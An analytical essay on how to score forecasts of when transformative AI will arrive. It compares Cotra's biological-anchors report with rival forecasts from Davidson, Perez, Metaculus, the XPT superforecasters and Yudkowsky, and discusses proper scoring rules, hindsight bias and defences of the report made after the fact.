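In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months writing and debating forecasts. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual forecasters did not beat the baselines "nothing changes" or "the trend continues". One reason is that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that didn't happen.

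Skill scores for a single yes-or-no event can also reward a forecaster for misstating her belief. Suppose she believes TAI has an 18% chance of arriving by 2036, and a grader divides her Brier penalty by that of a baseline forecast of 8%. The baseline's penalty is 0.85 if TAI arrives and 0.0064 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes the same error count 132 times as much if TAI doesn't arrive. She would get her best expected skill score by stating about 0.2%. For TAI, a grader should use the likelihood ratio instead.

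Davidson's forecast is a natural baseline for TAI because it uses little beyond the effort people have put into AI and their lack of success so far. Forecasters who claim to know more than that ought to do better. But even a forecast based on so little information can vary widely. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, finds that plausible settings other than his central ones give probabilities from 1% to 18% by 2036. Cotra's best-guess model also gives 18% by that year.

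A participant in *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020) used an even simpler rule, that something has a 50% chance of lasting twice as long as it already has. AI research began in 1956, so it was 64 years old, and the rule gives a t/(64 + t) chance of AGI within t years. The median is 2084, but the chance by 2036 is 16/80, or 20%, slightly more than Cotra's. If TAI arrived by 2036, Cotra's best guess would beat Davidson's central estimate by 2.25 to 1 and lose very narrowly to this formula, which uses no information about computers. Another participant objected that the formula always makes the next few months the most likely time for AGI, although people knew enough in 2020 to rule that out. That is a good reason to prefer Davidson's baseline, and a grader could have given it in 2020.

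### Choosing rivals without looking at the results

A grader who lists rival forecasters from memory in 2026 will mostly remember those who now look good or foolish. To avoid this, the grader can include every forecast published before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, provided it names an event and gives at least one date with a probability.

The cut-off involves some hindsight, since people remember ChatGPT because of what followed. But it treats early and late forecasts alike, and it settles some cases that people might otherwise argue about. For example, Epoch AI lists a median of 2043 for Samotsvety, a team with an excellent record in forecasting contests. That figure comes from a January 2023 update with significantly shorter timelines than the team's September 2022 report, and only the September report qualifies.

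The rule still allows forecasts made up to two years after Cotra's. Forecasters learned a lot in those two years, and Cotra raised her own probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. Forecasts from autumn 2022 should therefore be compared with her August 2022 update, and her original report with forecasts from 2020 and 2021.

### The field before ChatGPT

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists three surveys of AI researchers from before 2020, with medians of 2060, 2061 and 2068. These medians are for "human-level machine intelligence", which the 2017 survey defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a higher bar than TAI. A 2022 survey had a median of 2059. Only 17% of the 4,271 researchers who received it replied, and Epoch AI notes that people who expect AI soon may have been more inclined to answer.

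The 2020 forum thread is a closer match for Cotra's report because participants posted whole distributions in August, a month before she released her draft. A mixture of those distributions, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047. Kokotajlo's median was late 2034.

AI researcher Ethan Perez gave a 25% chance to AGI from scaling up and combining existing techniques. He thought this required success in language (3/4 chance), then vision (2/3), then acting in the world (1/2). His median dates put the three stages about 2.5, 6.5 and 8.5 years away, so AGI would come around 2029 if this route worked. He gave the other 75% to a route that needs fundamental breakthroughs, and spread it evenly over the century, with 15 percentage points falling after 2100.

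By October 2022, when the tournament closed, 314 people had forecast the date of AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. One of the tournament's questions was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, so it specified who would judge the outcome.

| Forecast | Made in | By 2030 | By 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez | August 2020 | 22% | 48% | about 2053 |
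| Cotra, best-guess model | September 2020 | 8% | 47% | 2052 |
| Davidson | March 2021 | 6% | 11% | after 2100 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2022 | 12% | 40% | 2059 |
| Cotra, personal update | August 2022 | 15% | 60% | 2040 |
| Metaculus | October 2022 | 29% | 63% | 2039 |
| Tournament's superforecasters | October 2022 | 1% | 20.5% | about 2077 |
| Tournament's AI experts (five people) | October 2022 | 9% | 46% | about 2055 |

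The figures in Perez's row are derived from his description, and the tournament's medians are interpolated. In 2020, Cotra's forecast was a few years later than the forum's mixture and about ten years earlier than the researchers' forecast. By autumn 2022, her forecast and Metaculus's were a year apart.

Some forecasts in the table differ because they answer different questions. On 31 October 2022, Metaculus users had a median of 2028 for a weak definition of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. The tournament also asked for the date of an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and the experts' was 2046.

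When the organisers asked about TAI directly, the superforecasters gave it a 3.8% chance by 2070. The question defined TAI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. That threshold is lower than Cotra's 20–30%, but the growth has to actually happen. The same group gave such growth a 3% chance by 2100. A group's median can't be lower for the longer period unless some members contradict themselves, so the decimal place in 3.8% means very little. The survey also ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so some of the answers fall outside the cut-off.

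### Thirty-five million dollars

Training costs are the best direct test of Cotra's forecasts against the tournament's, because both sets of forecasts covered them and there is already an outcome. The organisers asked how much developers would spend on computation for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' medians were $35 million, $100 million and about $300 million. The largest known training run of 2025 cost about $490 million, so spending passed their median for 2050 about 25 years early.

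Cotra made her forecast two years before the others and was off by a factor of two. But according to Hadshar, when Cotra revisited the report in 2022, she lowered her estimate of the chance of a billion-dollar training run by 2025.

The experts did slightly better than the superforecasters. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives the experts' median forecast for 2024 as $60 million, the same amount Epoch AI estimated developers were already spending in 2023. The experts had started with a higher forecast and lowered it after talking to the superforecasters.

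The teams' reasons, quoted by Hadshar, were that training costs seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for a few years, technology companies were cutting budgets, and developers might run out of text to train on. One team pointed out that spending should have reached between $200 million and $1.5 billion in 2021 if it were still on trend, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. This is weak evidence against Cotra's trend, which was much less steep than the team's and had spending at about $80 million by the end of 2021.

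Some forecasters estimating future computation prices relied on an outdated Wikipedia article linked in the question. As a result, they predicted prices higher than those already available.

The superforecasters were more accurate than Cotra on algorithmic progress. They expected the computation needed to recognise images to halve every 1.6 years, which is a gain of about 1.5× a year, while she had assumed 1.2× to 1.4× a year for transformative AI. Later estimates that are suitable for her model range from about 1.7× to 3× a year. However, the superforecasters' question covered only image recognition, where Cotra also expected faster progress than for transformative AI.

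Replacing Cotra's figures for spending, prices and algorithms with the superforecasters' moves her model's median date for TAI from about 2050 to about 2090 and lowers the probability of TAI by 2050 from 46% to 20%. Hadshar finds that slower growth in spending after 2025 contributes more to this shift than any other change. The superforecasters' spending forecasts have also been their least accurate so far. They would probably have rejected the rest of Cotra's model, so 2090 isn't their forecast of TAI.

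They also did poorly on what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the probabilities that each group had given to the results on four tests:

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of the four tests favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. These ratios are a better guide than their product, 65 to 1, which is far too high because the tests are not independent.

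The tournament provides little evidence that the experts' long-range forecasts also deserve more trust. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, although the organisers rewarded good arguments.

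### Eight medians from 2017

In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord ran an exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which eight people drew their cumulative probability curves for AGI without seeing each other's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord gave these results in reply to a 2025 forum post in which Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could contradict his account of what Open Philanthropy and researchers in Oxford used to believe about timelines.

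The exercise's middle forecast was 2034, sixteen years earlier than Cotra's median, and it was made three years before her report. If the exercise had been public at the time, it would be one of the most important rival forecasts. It also makes it harder to claim that nobody close to Open Philanthropy's circle could have expected AGI in the 2030s.

Nobody knows how many similar records remain unpublished. Suppose 100 groups ran private exercises in 2017, of which 25 produced medians in the 2030s and 75 produced later ones. In 2025, people from 15 of the early groups mention their results because they have held up well, and people from 6 of the late groups do. Even if everyone who came forward was honest, a count of the published records would show that 15 out of 21, or 71%, expected AGI in the 2030s, when the true share was 25%.

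Ord's reply is better than most late evidence because he gave all eight medians, including 2054 and 2079. But he was answering a request for this kind of evidence, and someone whose exercise had come out at 2070 had little reason to reply. He also published only the medians. With the full curves, a grader could calculate how much probability each person had put on the years up to 2026.

The exercise is good evidence that eight informed people held these views, but weak evidence of how common the views were. It doesn't meet the rule for rivals because it wasn't public before ChatGPT. A grader who makes an exception for it should first ask other institutions to share their unpublished forecasts.

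### A direction without a distribution

In December 2021, Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that Cotra's median was too late and that one could have known this in advance. He thought brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. By analogy, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers from this that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

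This alone would make Cotra's estimate worthless, but it wouldn't show that her date is too late. Her date would tend to be too late because researchers gain knowledge, rarely lose it, and actively look for methods that need less compute, so an estimate based on today's best method will tend to overstate the compute required.

Cotra's model assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied that assumption to the past. It seemed to imply that someone with 2006 methods and about fifty times the computation could have matched any result of 2021, which he found absurd. Algorithmic progress turned out to be Cotra's worst input, and the error was in the direction Yudkowsky had argued, though he didn't estimate how large the correction should be.

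He declined to give a distribution because he considered naming years harmful to clear thinking. He did concede that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. Other remarks add a little:

- In 1999, as a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself to superintelligence. He brings this up in the 2021 essay as a mistake.
- In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would wipe out humanity by 1 January 2030. Astral Codex Ten describes the odds as not totally serious.
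- On 2 December 2022 he guessed that scaling up ChatGPT would not be enough for AGI, and that AGI would take surprisingly long. Parents conceiving then, he wrote, "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten.

That child would start kindergarten in 2028 or 2029. If "a fair chance" means 50%, the remark implies a median of about 2028 for human extinction, but the phrase could also mean 30% or 80%. The remark came two days after the cut-off. The last two items concern extinction, which could come years after TAI or not at all, so neither can be used as a TAI forecast without further assumptions.

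On one view, Yudkowsky's claim of "earlier than Cotra thinks" can't be scored, because medians of 2025 and 2045 both fit it and would get very different penalties for almost any outcome. Someone who states only a direction can also count every early arrival as a success, without being penalized for getting the year wrong as someone who published a curve would be. On this view, Yudkowsky made a good argument but no forecast, and he should be left out of the ranking.

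Predicting that TAI will arrive earlier than another forecaster's median implies a probability. Cotra gave TAI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, so a rival with an earlier median must give it more than 50%. If TAI arrives by then, the rival beats Cotra, but by less than 2 to 1, because no probability can exceed 100%. If it doesn't, Cotra wins by more the more confident the rival was. A rival who gave 60% would lose by 1.25 to 1, and one who gave 90% would lose by 5 to 1.

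The second answer seems right but incomplete, and it gives Yudkowsky limited credit. Even being entirely right about the direction would be weaker evidence than the difference between Cotra and Perez if TAI arrived in 2028. He would need to have said how much earlier TAI would arrive to earn more credit.

### If TAI arrived in 2028, 2035 or 2050

Forecasts that include enough figures can be ranked under different possible outcomes. The next table shows how many percentage points each forecast gives to each year, with probability spread evenly between the dates that have figures. It treats all the forecasts as if they concerned the same event. For Karnofsky, it uses his own figures and counts his "more than 10%" by 2036 as 10%. Epoch AI's review lists him at 24% by 2030, but that number comes from a curve fitted without his 2036 figure.

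| Forecast | 2028 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Perez, August 2020 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Cotra, August 2022 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Cotra, best-guess model, 2020 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Davidson, March 2021 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Superforecasters, October 2022 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

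On the log score, Cotra's 2020 model would rank fifth of eight if TAI arrived in 2028, fourth if it arrived in 2035 and first if it arrived in 2050. It would beat Davidson's baseline in all three cases, by about 1.6 to 1, 3 to 1 and 10 to 1 respectively. The superforecasters would have negative skill if TAI arrived in 2028, losing to that baseline by 4 to 1, but would beat it in the other two cases.

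Perez and Cotra are the fairest pair to compare, since they wrote within weeks of each other and gave almost the same probability of arrival by 2050. An arrival in 2028 would favour Perez by 3.5 to 1 and an arrival in 2035 by 1.4 to 1, while an arrival in 2050 would favour Cotra by 2.8 to 1. Their medians are about a year apart, so a grader who compared only medians would miss this disagreement.

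Small differences in the table depend on the even spread and on the choice of score. In 2028, for example, the researchers' survey comes just ahead of Cotra's 2022 update on the log score. The CRPS would reverse that order, because it gives credit for near misses and Cotra put much more probability on the 2030s.

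## Claims of vindication after the fact

TAI has not arrived, so none of these forecasters has been proved right yet, but people are already declaring winners. In February 2026, Scott Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten that Cotra had built a good model but got one important number wrong. In a blunter reply on the forum LessWrong, one writer called Cotra's forecast bad and Yudkowsky's much better. Others defend Cotra's report because it allowed for an early date or because nobody had a better method at the time.

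These verdicts mostly assume that TAI will come well before 2050. That may well be true, but much less follows from it than the people making the claims tend to think.

### Judging 2020 from 2026

Anyone who grades a 2020 forecast today knows how the early 2020s went, and people are bad at setting such knowledge aside. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). His participants read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told one group nothing about the result, and told each of the other four groups that a different one of four possible outcomes had happened. Participants then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

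People who had not been told the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. False results had a similar effect. People who had read, wrongly, that the Gurkhas won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among those not told the result. The bias remained when Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result.

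Going from 34% to 57% multiplies the probability by 1.7, while an arrival in 2035 would favour Perez over Cotra by only 1.4 to 1. A judge's inflated sense of what was foreseeable in 2020 could therefore easily outweigh the real difference between two forecasters.

People also misremember their own forecasts once they believe they know the outcome. Before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students for the probabilities of possible results, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. They later asked the students to recall their answers. After three to six months, 84% of the students showed the bias, remembering higher probabilities than they had given for things they believed had happened and lower ones for things they believed had not.

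In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2025 forum post about Open Philanthropy, Kokotajlo recalled that he had once gone through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed the settings he disagreed with, and got a median of about 2030. His recollection alone would be weak evidence of what he thought at the time, but his account is credible because the published record of his forecasts also puts him at 2030 in November 2020.

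### "The early date was inside the distribution"

Cotra's model gave TAI a 10% chance by 2031, as Astral Codex Ten noted in 2022. Her defenders can therefore say, correctly, that an arrival around 2030 would not refute her. But this is a very weak test, because a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the next thousand years would also pass it.

A proper score gives credit in proportion to the probability. Cotra's best guess puts the probability of TAI by the end of 2030 at about 9%. If TAI arrived by then, her log penalty would be 2.4, and a rival who had said 50% would beat her by between 5 and 6 to 1. She would beat the tournament's superforecasters, who gave it 1%, by 9 to 1. Her 9% would therefore deserve some praise relative to the superforecasters and some blame relative to the rival. Saying that the outcome fell "inside the distribution" doesn't distinguish the two.

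Which number the defender has in mind also matters. Karnofsky's summary of the evidence lists Cotra's report as giving "more than 10%" by 2036, while *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* puts the same report's figure at 18%. If TAI arrives by 2036, the defender will be tempted to say that "more than 10%" meant 18%, or even 30%. If it doesn't, the defender can say the phrase meant only 10%. A grader should use the figure from Cotra's own model, and hold forecasters who gave only a lower limit to that limit.

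Yudkowsky rejects this whole line of defence, arguing in his December 2025 post that conceding a 10% chance by 2036 excuses nothing. In his comparison, a steamship has hit an iceberg and you are shouting at the passengers to get to the lifeboats. Just as a few start to listen, someone in a much more expensive suit stands up and explains that, by his expert analysis, there is a 10% chance of the ship sinking as early as next week.

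The comparison assumes that the evidence in 2020 was as plain as a hole in a ship's hull, which is the point in dispute. It is effective partly because everyone knows what happens to ships that hit icebergs. If the evidence was that plain, 10% was far too low, and any proper scoring rule will penalize the forecast accordingly in the event of an early arrival.

The story also shows that a 10% chance of sinking can be enough to justify evacuating. If staying on a sinking ship is 100 times as bad as evacuating unnecessarily, anyone who puts the chance of sinking above 1% should get into a lifeboat, including the man in the suit. Yudkowsky's complaint is really that calmly announcing 10% makes people sit down again when they should be evacuating.

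That is a complaint about what Open Philanthropy did with the number. One person who replied to Yudkowsky thought that most of the organisation's spending on AI safety had targeted scenarios with shorter timelines and greater danger than its published reports suggested. Yudkowsky answered that funders who tell researchers "this is probably many years away, but just in case" will get papers that reflect that view. I don't know who is right about the grants, but the answer doesn't affect the score, because how well Open Philanthropy used the forecast is a separate question from how good the forecast was.

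Cotra's and Yudkowsky's forecasts were closer than their dispute suggests. Cotra's best guess gives transformative AI about a 26% chance of arriving by 2040. If Yudkowsky's median in 2021 was 2040, as one reader of his essay inferred, an arrival by then would favour his forecast over hers by about 1.9 to 1, which is only modest evidence.

### "One wrong number spoiled a sound model"

Alexander defends the forecast. He argues that Cotra was right about the things her contemporaries doubted most, such as whether more computation would keep producing better AI. In his view, she "got killed on algorithmic progress" and made a few smaller errors in the same direction. He writes that correcting her estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to one that looks prescient today.

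This claim has some merit. Epoch AI did not choose its estimate of algorithmic progress to make Cotra's model produce a better answer, and her own figure for it is too low on any definition that fits the model. But Alexander himself lists growth in computation as a second number to correct, and the rerun that reached 2030 also needed a new guess about how much computation full automation takes.

A bigger problem is that people could have repaired the model in many ways, and several of them tried. Marius Hobbhahn published a detailed attempt in 2022, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. His best guess changed three main things:

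- Algorithms halve the required computation every 1.3 to 1.6 years, where Cotra had 2 to 3.5.
- A transformative model needs about a third of the brain's computation, where Cotra had ten times as much.
- The evolution anchor gets a weight of 3% and the genome anchor 1%, where Cotra gave each of them 10%.

He also assumed that chip prices would fall slightly more slowly, the only one of his disagreements that pushed the date later. The table shows his results alongside those from other versions of the model from the same period.

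| Version of the model | Median |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters' figures for spending, prices and algorithms | About 2090 |
| Cotra's best guess | About 2052 |
| Hobbhahn, personal view | About 2041 |
| Hobbhahn, best guess | About 2036 |
| Hobbhahn, aggressive | About 2032 |
| Kokotajlo's settings, from memory | About 2030 |

These versions span sixty years, and intelligent people supported each of them. Whatever date now looks right, somebody can point to a change to the model that would have produced it. Suppose there are eight reasonable changes, each with a 20% chance of landing close to the date people end up believing. If they are independent, the chance that at least one lands close is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. It is therefore not very surprising to find one change that rescues the model.

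A correct date also doesn't show which repair was correct. In the simple calculation with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, raising algorithmic progress to 3× a year moves the date to 2036. Hobbhahn also got 2036, but with algorithmic progress of only 1.5× to 1.7× a year, a much smaller compute requirement and different weights. If TAI arrives in 2036, both repairs will have given the right date despite their different assumptions.

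In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky predicted that somebody in 2040 would look back and find that everything had happened on trend since 2020, but that nobody could say in advance which trend they would pick. The 3× trend is a good candidate. Nobody had it in 2020, and people still argue about whether the right figure is nearer 1.7× or 60×.

### Who saw it coming

Some people did warn that the result depended on a few shaky inputs. According to Alexander, Nostalgebraist saw the model as little more than the assumption that Moore's Law (the long-run trend towards cheaper and faster chips) would continue. Nostalgebraist pointed out that with no further improvement in chips, the model's probability of TAI by 2100 fell from 78% under Cotra's projection to 34%.

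This sensitivity is real, but it concerns the end of the century, and moving between those two figures takes about seven orders of magnitude of progress in chips. It has little to do with why Cotra's median now looks late. If anything, Nostalgebraist's main worry was a reason to expect TAI later.

Nostalgebraist added, almost as an aside, that the forecast of algorithmic progress deserved even less trust. Alexander calls him "spiritually correct even if his bottom line (about Moore's Law) was wrong". I think this is too generous. Nostalgebraist criticised two of the model's four main components, and Cotra had herself named the same two as weak points. With only four components, it isn't very hard to name the one that later fails. He does deserve credit for the general warning that an elaborate model can depend on one or two guesses.

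Hobbhahn has a stronger claim to vindication because he gave replacement numbers and got the direction right on algorithms. Like others, he also complained that using fixed rates for chip prices and algorithms made the model overconfident. Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis that replaced these fixed rates with distributions might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial and given more probability to very early dates.

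But Hobbhahn had two more years of data than Cotra, and by December 2023 he thought even his aggressive version was too slow. He also thought his one correction towards later dates had probably been a mistake. He had measured chips by their speed at high-precision arithmetic, while AI developers had moved to cheaper low-precision arithmetic, where chip speeds were improving faster.

Other critics pointed the opposite way. Lin's *Biological Anchors external review* gave reasons why the AI designs of 2022 might not scale up to AGI at all. It was among the winners of a contest for criticism of effective altruism, the movement to which Open Philanthropy belongs. Anyone who says that "the critics" saw the error coming is leaving out critics like Lin, who pointed to a different one.

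### Nearly right

From the 1980s onwards, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts about world politics from 284 experts and followed up once the outcomes were known. He reported in *Theory-Driven Reasoning About Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999) that forecasts the experts made with at least 80% confidence came true only 45% of the time.

The experts who had been wrong rarely gave up the theories behind their forecasts. They said the conditions for the forecast had never been met, an outside shock had intervened, only the timing was wrong, or the predicted event had very nearly happened. For example, those who had expected the Communist Party to still rule the Soviet Union in 1993 could point to the coup of August 1991, when hardliners briefly seized power, and say they would have been right if the plotters had been slightly better.

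These defences may be true, and the coup might well have succeeded. But they are suspicious because Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed were much keener on them than experts whose forecasts had come true. He gave an earlier paper the subtitle *I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right*.

Someone who says that one wrong number spoiled Cotra's otherwise sound model is claiming that her forecast was almost right. To be consistent, they should also look for places where she was almost wrong. For example, her figure for the computation available to the largest training run in 2025 was nearly right only because her errors in spending and price almost cancelled. If her spending forecast had been exactly right, her computation figure would have been too low by more than half. Anyone who excuses the miss on algorithms because it was only one number should therefore give her less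 credit for the computation figure.

### "The errors cancelled"

Critics made fun of Cotra's anchors, especially the one based on the computation of every nervous system in evolutionary history. Alexander replies that this hardly matters, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He says that using only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a medium horizon, barely changes the forecast.

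The arithmetic here holds up well. Averaging the exponents of the six medians with Cotra's weights gives about 3.5×10^34 FLOP, close to the medium-horizon anchor's median of 3×10^34. Even the notorious evolution anchor has little effect on the date. Dropping it lowers the average by 0.8 orders of magnitude, which brings the date forward by about two years at Cotra's long-run growth rate of 2.4× a year.

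The LessWrong reply to Alexander argues by analogy and doesn't dispute the arithmetic. In the analogy, a government economist forecasts growth of 2.5%. His lower tail comes from the possibility that Christ returns and ends all work, and his upper tail from the possibility that aliens arrive with better technology. The two tails cancel, but the prime minister would still want a new economist, because whoever put those tails in the forecast probably didn't take much more care over the middle.

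I find this about half convincing. It's a good reason for readers to trust Cotra's judgement less when they have nothing else to go on. But the medium-horizon anchor has its own argument about synapses, parameters and training examples, which readers can assess without considering worms.

The reply is stronger on averaging in general. Averaging doesn't correct a mistake that all the estimates share, which is also a problem when forecasters read each other. Cotra's anchors share at least one assumption, that the computation used by living things is evidence about the computation AI needs. Yudkowsky rejects that assumption and argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that if you do the wrong thing in enough ways, one of them "may be right by coincidence".

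The six anchors are rival hypotheses, not measurements of one quantity, and Cotra's curve is a mixture of them. Extreme hypotheses can leave the median of a mixture unchanged, but they widen the distribution, so they don't cancel for other purposes, particularly for estimating the chance of an early arrival.

We can check this roughly for 2036. In Cotra's projections, the computation a developer could afford grows 1.8× a year, from 4×10^26 FLOP in 2025 to about 2.6×10^29 in 2036. Under the short-horizon anchor, better algorithms halve the requirement every three years, reducing it by a factor of 40 between 2020 and 2036. The 2036 figure is therefore equivalent to about 10^31 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is the anchor's median requirement, so this anchor contributes about half of its 20% weight. The lifetime anchor requires far less computation and contributes nearly all of its 5%. Together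 they account for about 15 of the 18 percentage points that the model assigns to TAI by 2036.

The defence that the errors cancelled is hard to reconcile with the defence that the early date was inside the distribution. The early probability came mostly from the two lowest anchors, one of which Cotra raised by four orders of magnitude because she thought it gave far too little computation. A defender who says those anchors made no difference can't also take credit for the 18%.

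Alexander goes further and says the weighted average got close to the real value, but nobody knows that value because nobody has trained a transformative model. He also thinks the necessary horizon may be a few weeks to a few months, which would make all three of Cotra's horizons wrong by at least a factor of ten. He adds that the result may have been luck and that it is still hard to tell.

### "The critic was right"

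If transformative AI comes early, Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's median was too late. He also gave his reasons, so we can ask whether things have happened the way he expected.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AI developers would find an approach that used computation differently, rather than just doing what Cotra imagined faster. He suspected that the exact design of GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the day, would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3. It might behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better".

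Alexander sees no such change of approach so far. He counts two kinks in the trends, the first around 2010, when training runs began to grow much faster. Cotra knew about that one. The second came in 2024 with *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them by rewarding correct results, and they do better with more computation per answer. Alexander finds the second kink interesting but too small to be the paradigm shift he understood Yudkowsky to be predicting.

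According to the LessWrong reply, this is exactly what Yudkowsky was talking about. AI kept improving quickly even though GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Cotra's formula covers the computation for training a model, but reasoning models get part of their ability from computation done after training, which certainly looks like a different way of using it.

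A commenter on the reply estimated the gain at about two years of progress, almost for free, but thought it could not go on for long because very long chains of reasoning soon cost more than hiring a person. Two years at the pace in Alexander's comparison (10.7× a year) is about two orders of magnitude of effective compute, or a sixth of the distance between GPT-3 and the middle of Cotra's distribution. At Cotra's own slower pace, the same gain would move her date from 2052 to about 2047. This helps Yudkowsky's case, but it can't account for most of the difference between Cotra's median and the dates people discuss now.

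Whether reasoning models are a new paradigm depends on what the word means, and Yudkowsky left a clue about how low he set the bar. He discussed *mixture-of-experts*, a technique in which only some parts of a network work on each input. An improved version would still be deep learning, he wrote, but even such a small shift would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it cut costs faster than by half every two years. (He didn't expect this technique in particular to go anywhere. Many of the largest models now use it.)

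By that standard, Yudkowsky has already been proved right. Algorithmic progress of 3× a year halves costs every seven or eight months, and even 1.7× a year halves them in about sixteen. But then his "paradigm shift" and Alexander's "one wrong number" describe the same error. Yudkowsky said better ideas would arrive faster than Cotra assumed, and Alexander says she underestimated algorithmic progress. They disagree about whether to call this a flaw in the method or in one of its inputs.

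On a stricter reading, the new approach must replace large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, and that has not happened. Yudkowsky's guess about scaling up GPT-3 remains untested, because it concerned a network with about 3×10^14 parameters and unchanged methods, and nobody has built one. "The conditions were never met" is on Tetlock's list of defences, but it is legitimate here because Yudkowsky stated the conditions in 2021.

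Alexander gives him credit for a different argument. Either deep learning would succeed quickly, or researchers would get tired of waiting and invent something better before the 2050s. In both cases TAI comes sooner than Cotra's median. This is good reasoning regardless of the outcome, since adding another route can only raise the probability of TAI by a given date. Cotra's model gave deep learning a 47% chance of reaching TAI by 2050. If some other route had a 30% chance of succeeding by then in the worlds where deep learning didn't, the total would rise to 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.3, or 63%.

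Alexander then observes that "it turned out to be the first one". Yudkowsky had considered that branch the less promising of the two, because he thought the existing approach would probably stall. The fast progress of deep learning since 2021 therefore supports Yudkowsky's conclusion that Cotra's date was too late, but counts somewhat against his reasons for it. Someone who predicted short timelines *because* they expected deep learning to keep working, as Kokotajlo did, has a better claim to vindication.

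Yudkowsky also objected that the report's date was suspiciously conventional, citing a rule he attributes to Charles Platt that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that comparing the report with earlier failed forecasts does little to undermine it. Forecasts made before ChatGPT support him, since medians from autumn 2022 ranged from 17 years away on Metaculus to 55 among the superforecasters.

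### "Nobody had a better method"

Karnofsky had a more modest view of the report from the start. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he said he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method very useful. He wrote this before ChatGPT, so he was not making excuses for a forecast that had begun to look late.

A bound is hard to score. If the report meant only that TAI probably won't take longer than some distant date, an early arrival is consistent with it and counts neither against the report nor much in its favor. Cotra's evolution anchor also works as an upper bound only if researchers could in principle search for intelligence as evolution did. Lin objects that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that contains a suitable one and that a computer could search efficiently.

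People who defend the report as the best method available usually ask what the alternative was. Yudkowsky's answer in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* was to throw the model out, so it couldn't influence anyone's thinking, and to plan on no more than two years' warning. This is quite good advice about how to prepare. But as he conceded, a funder who has to divide money between urgent and slow projects is acting on some probability, whether or not she writes it down.

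Still, calling a forecast the "best available" only ranks it against others and doesn't show how much to trust it. In 2022, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* called the report a big step towards modelling what drives AI progress, but doubted that it should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much, because its estimates of the required computation span more than 20 orders of magnitude.

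The difference is easy to put into numbers. Let w be the weight a reader gives to Cotra's 18% by 2036, with the rest going to Davidson's 8%:

p = w × 18% + (1 − w) × 8%

A reader who barely trusts the model (w = 0.2) ends up at 10%, and one who trusts it a lot (w = 0.8) ends up at 16%. Both could agree that no better model existed, and both would have told Open Philanthropy that TAI by 2036 was a serious possibility, which was most of what it needed to know. The dispute over the method matters much more to someone who wanted to know whether the median was 2035 or 2055, and that person would have been wise to give the model a low weight.

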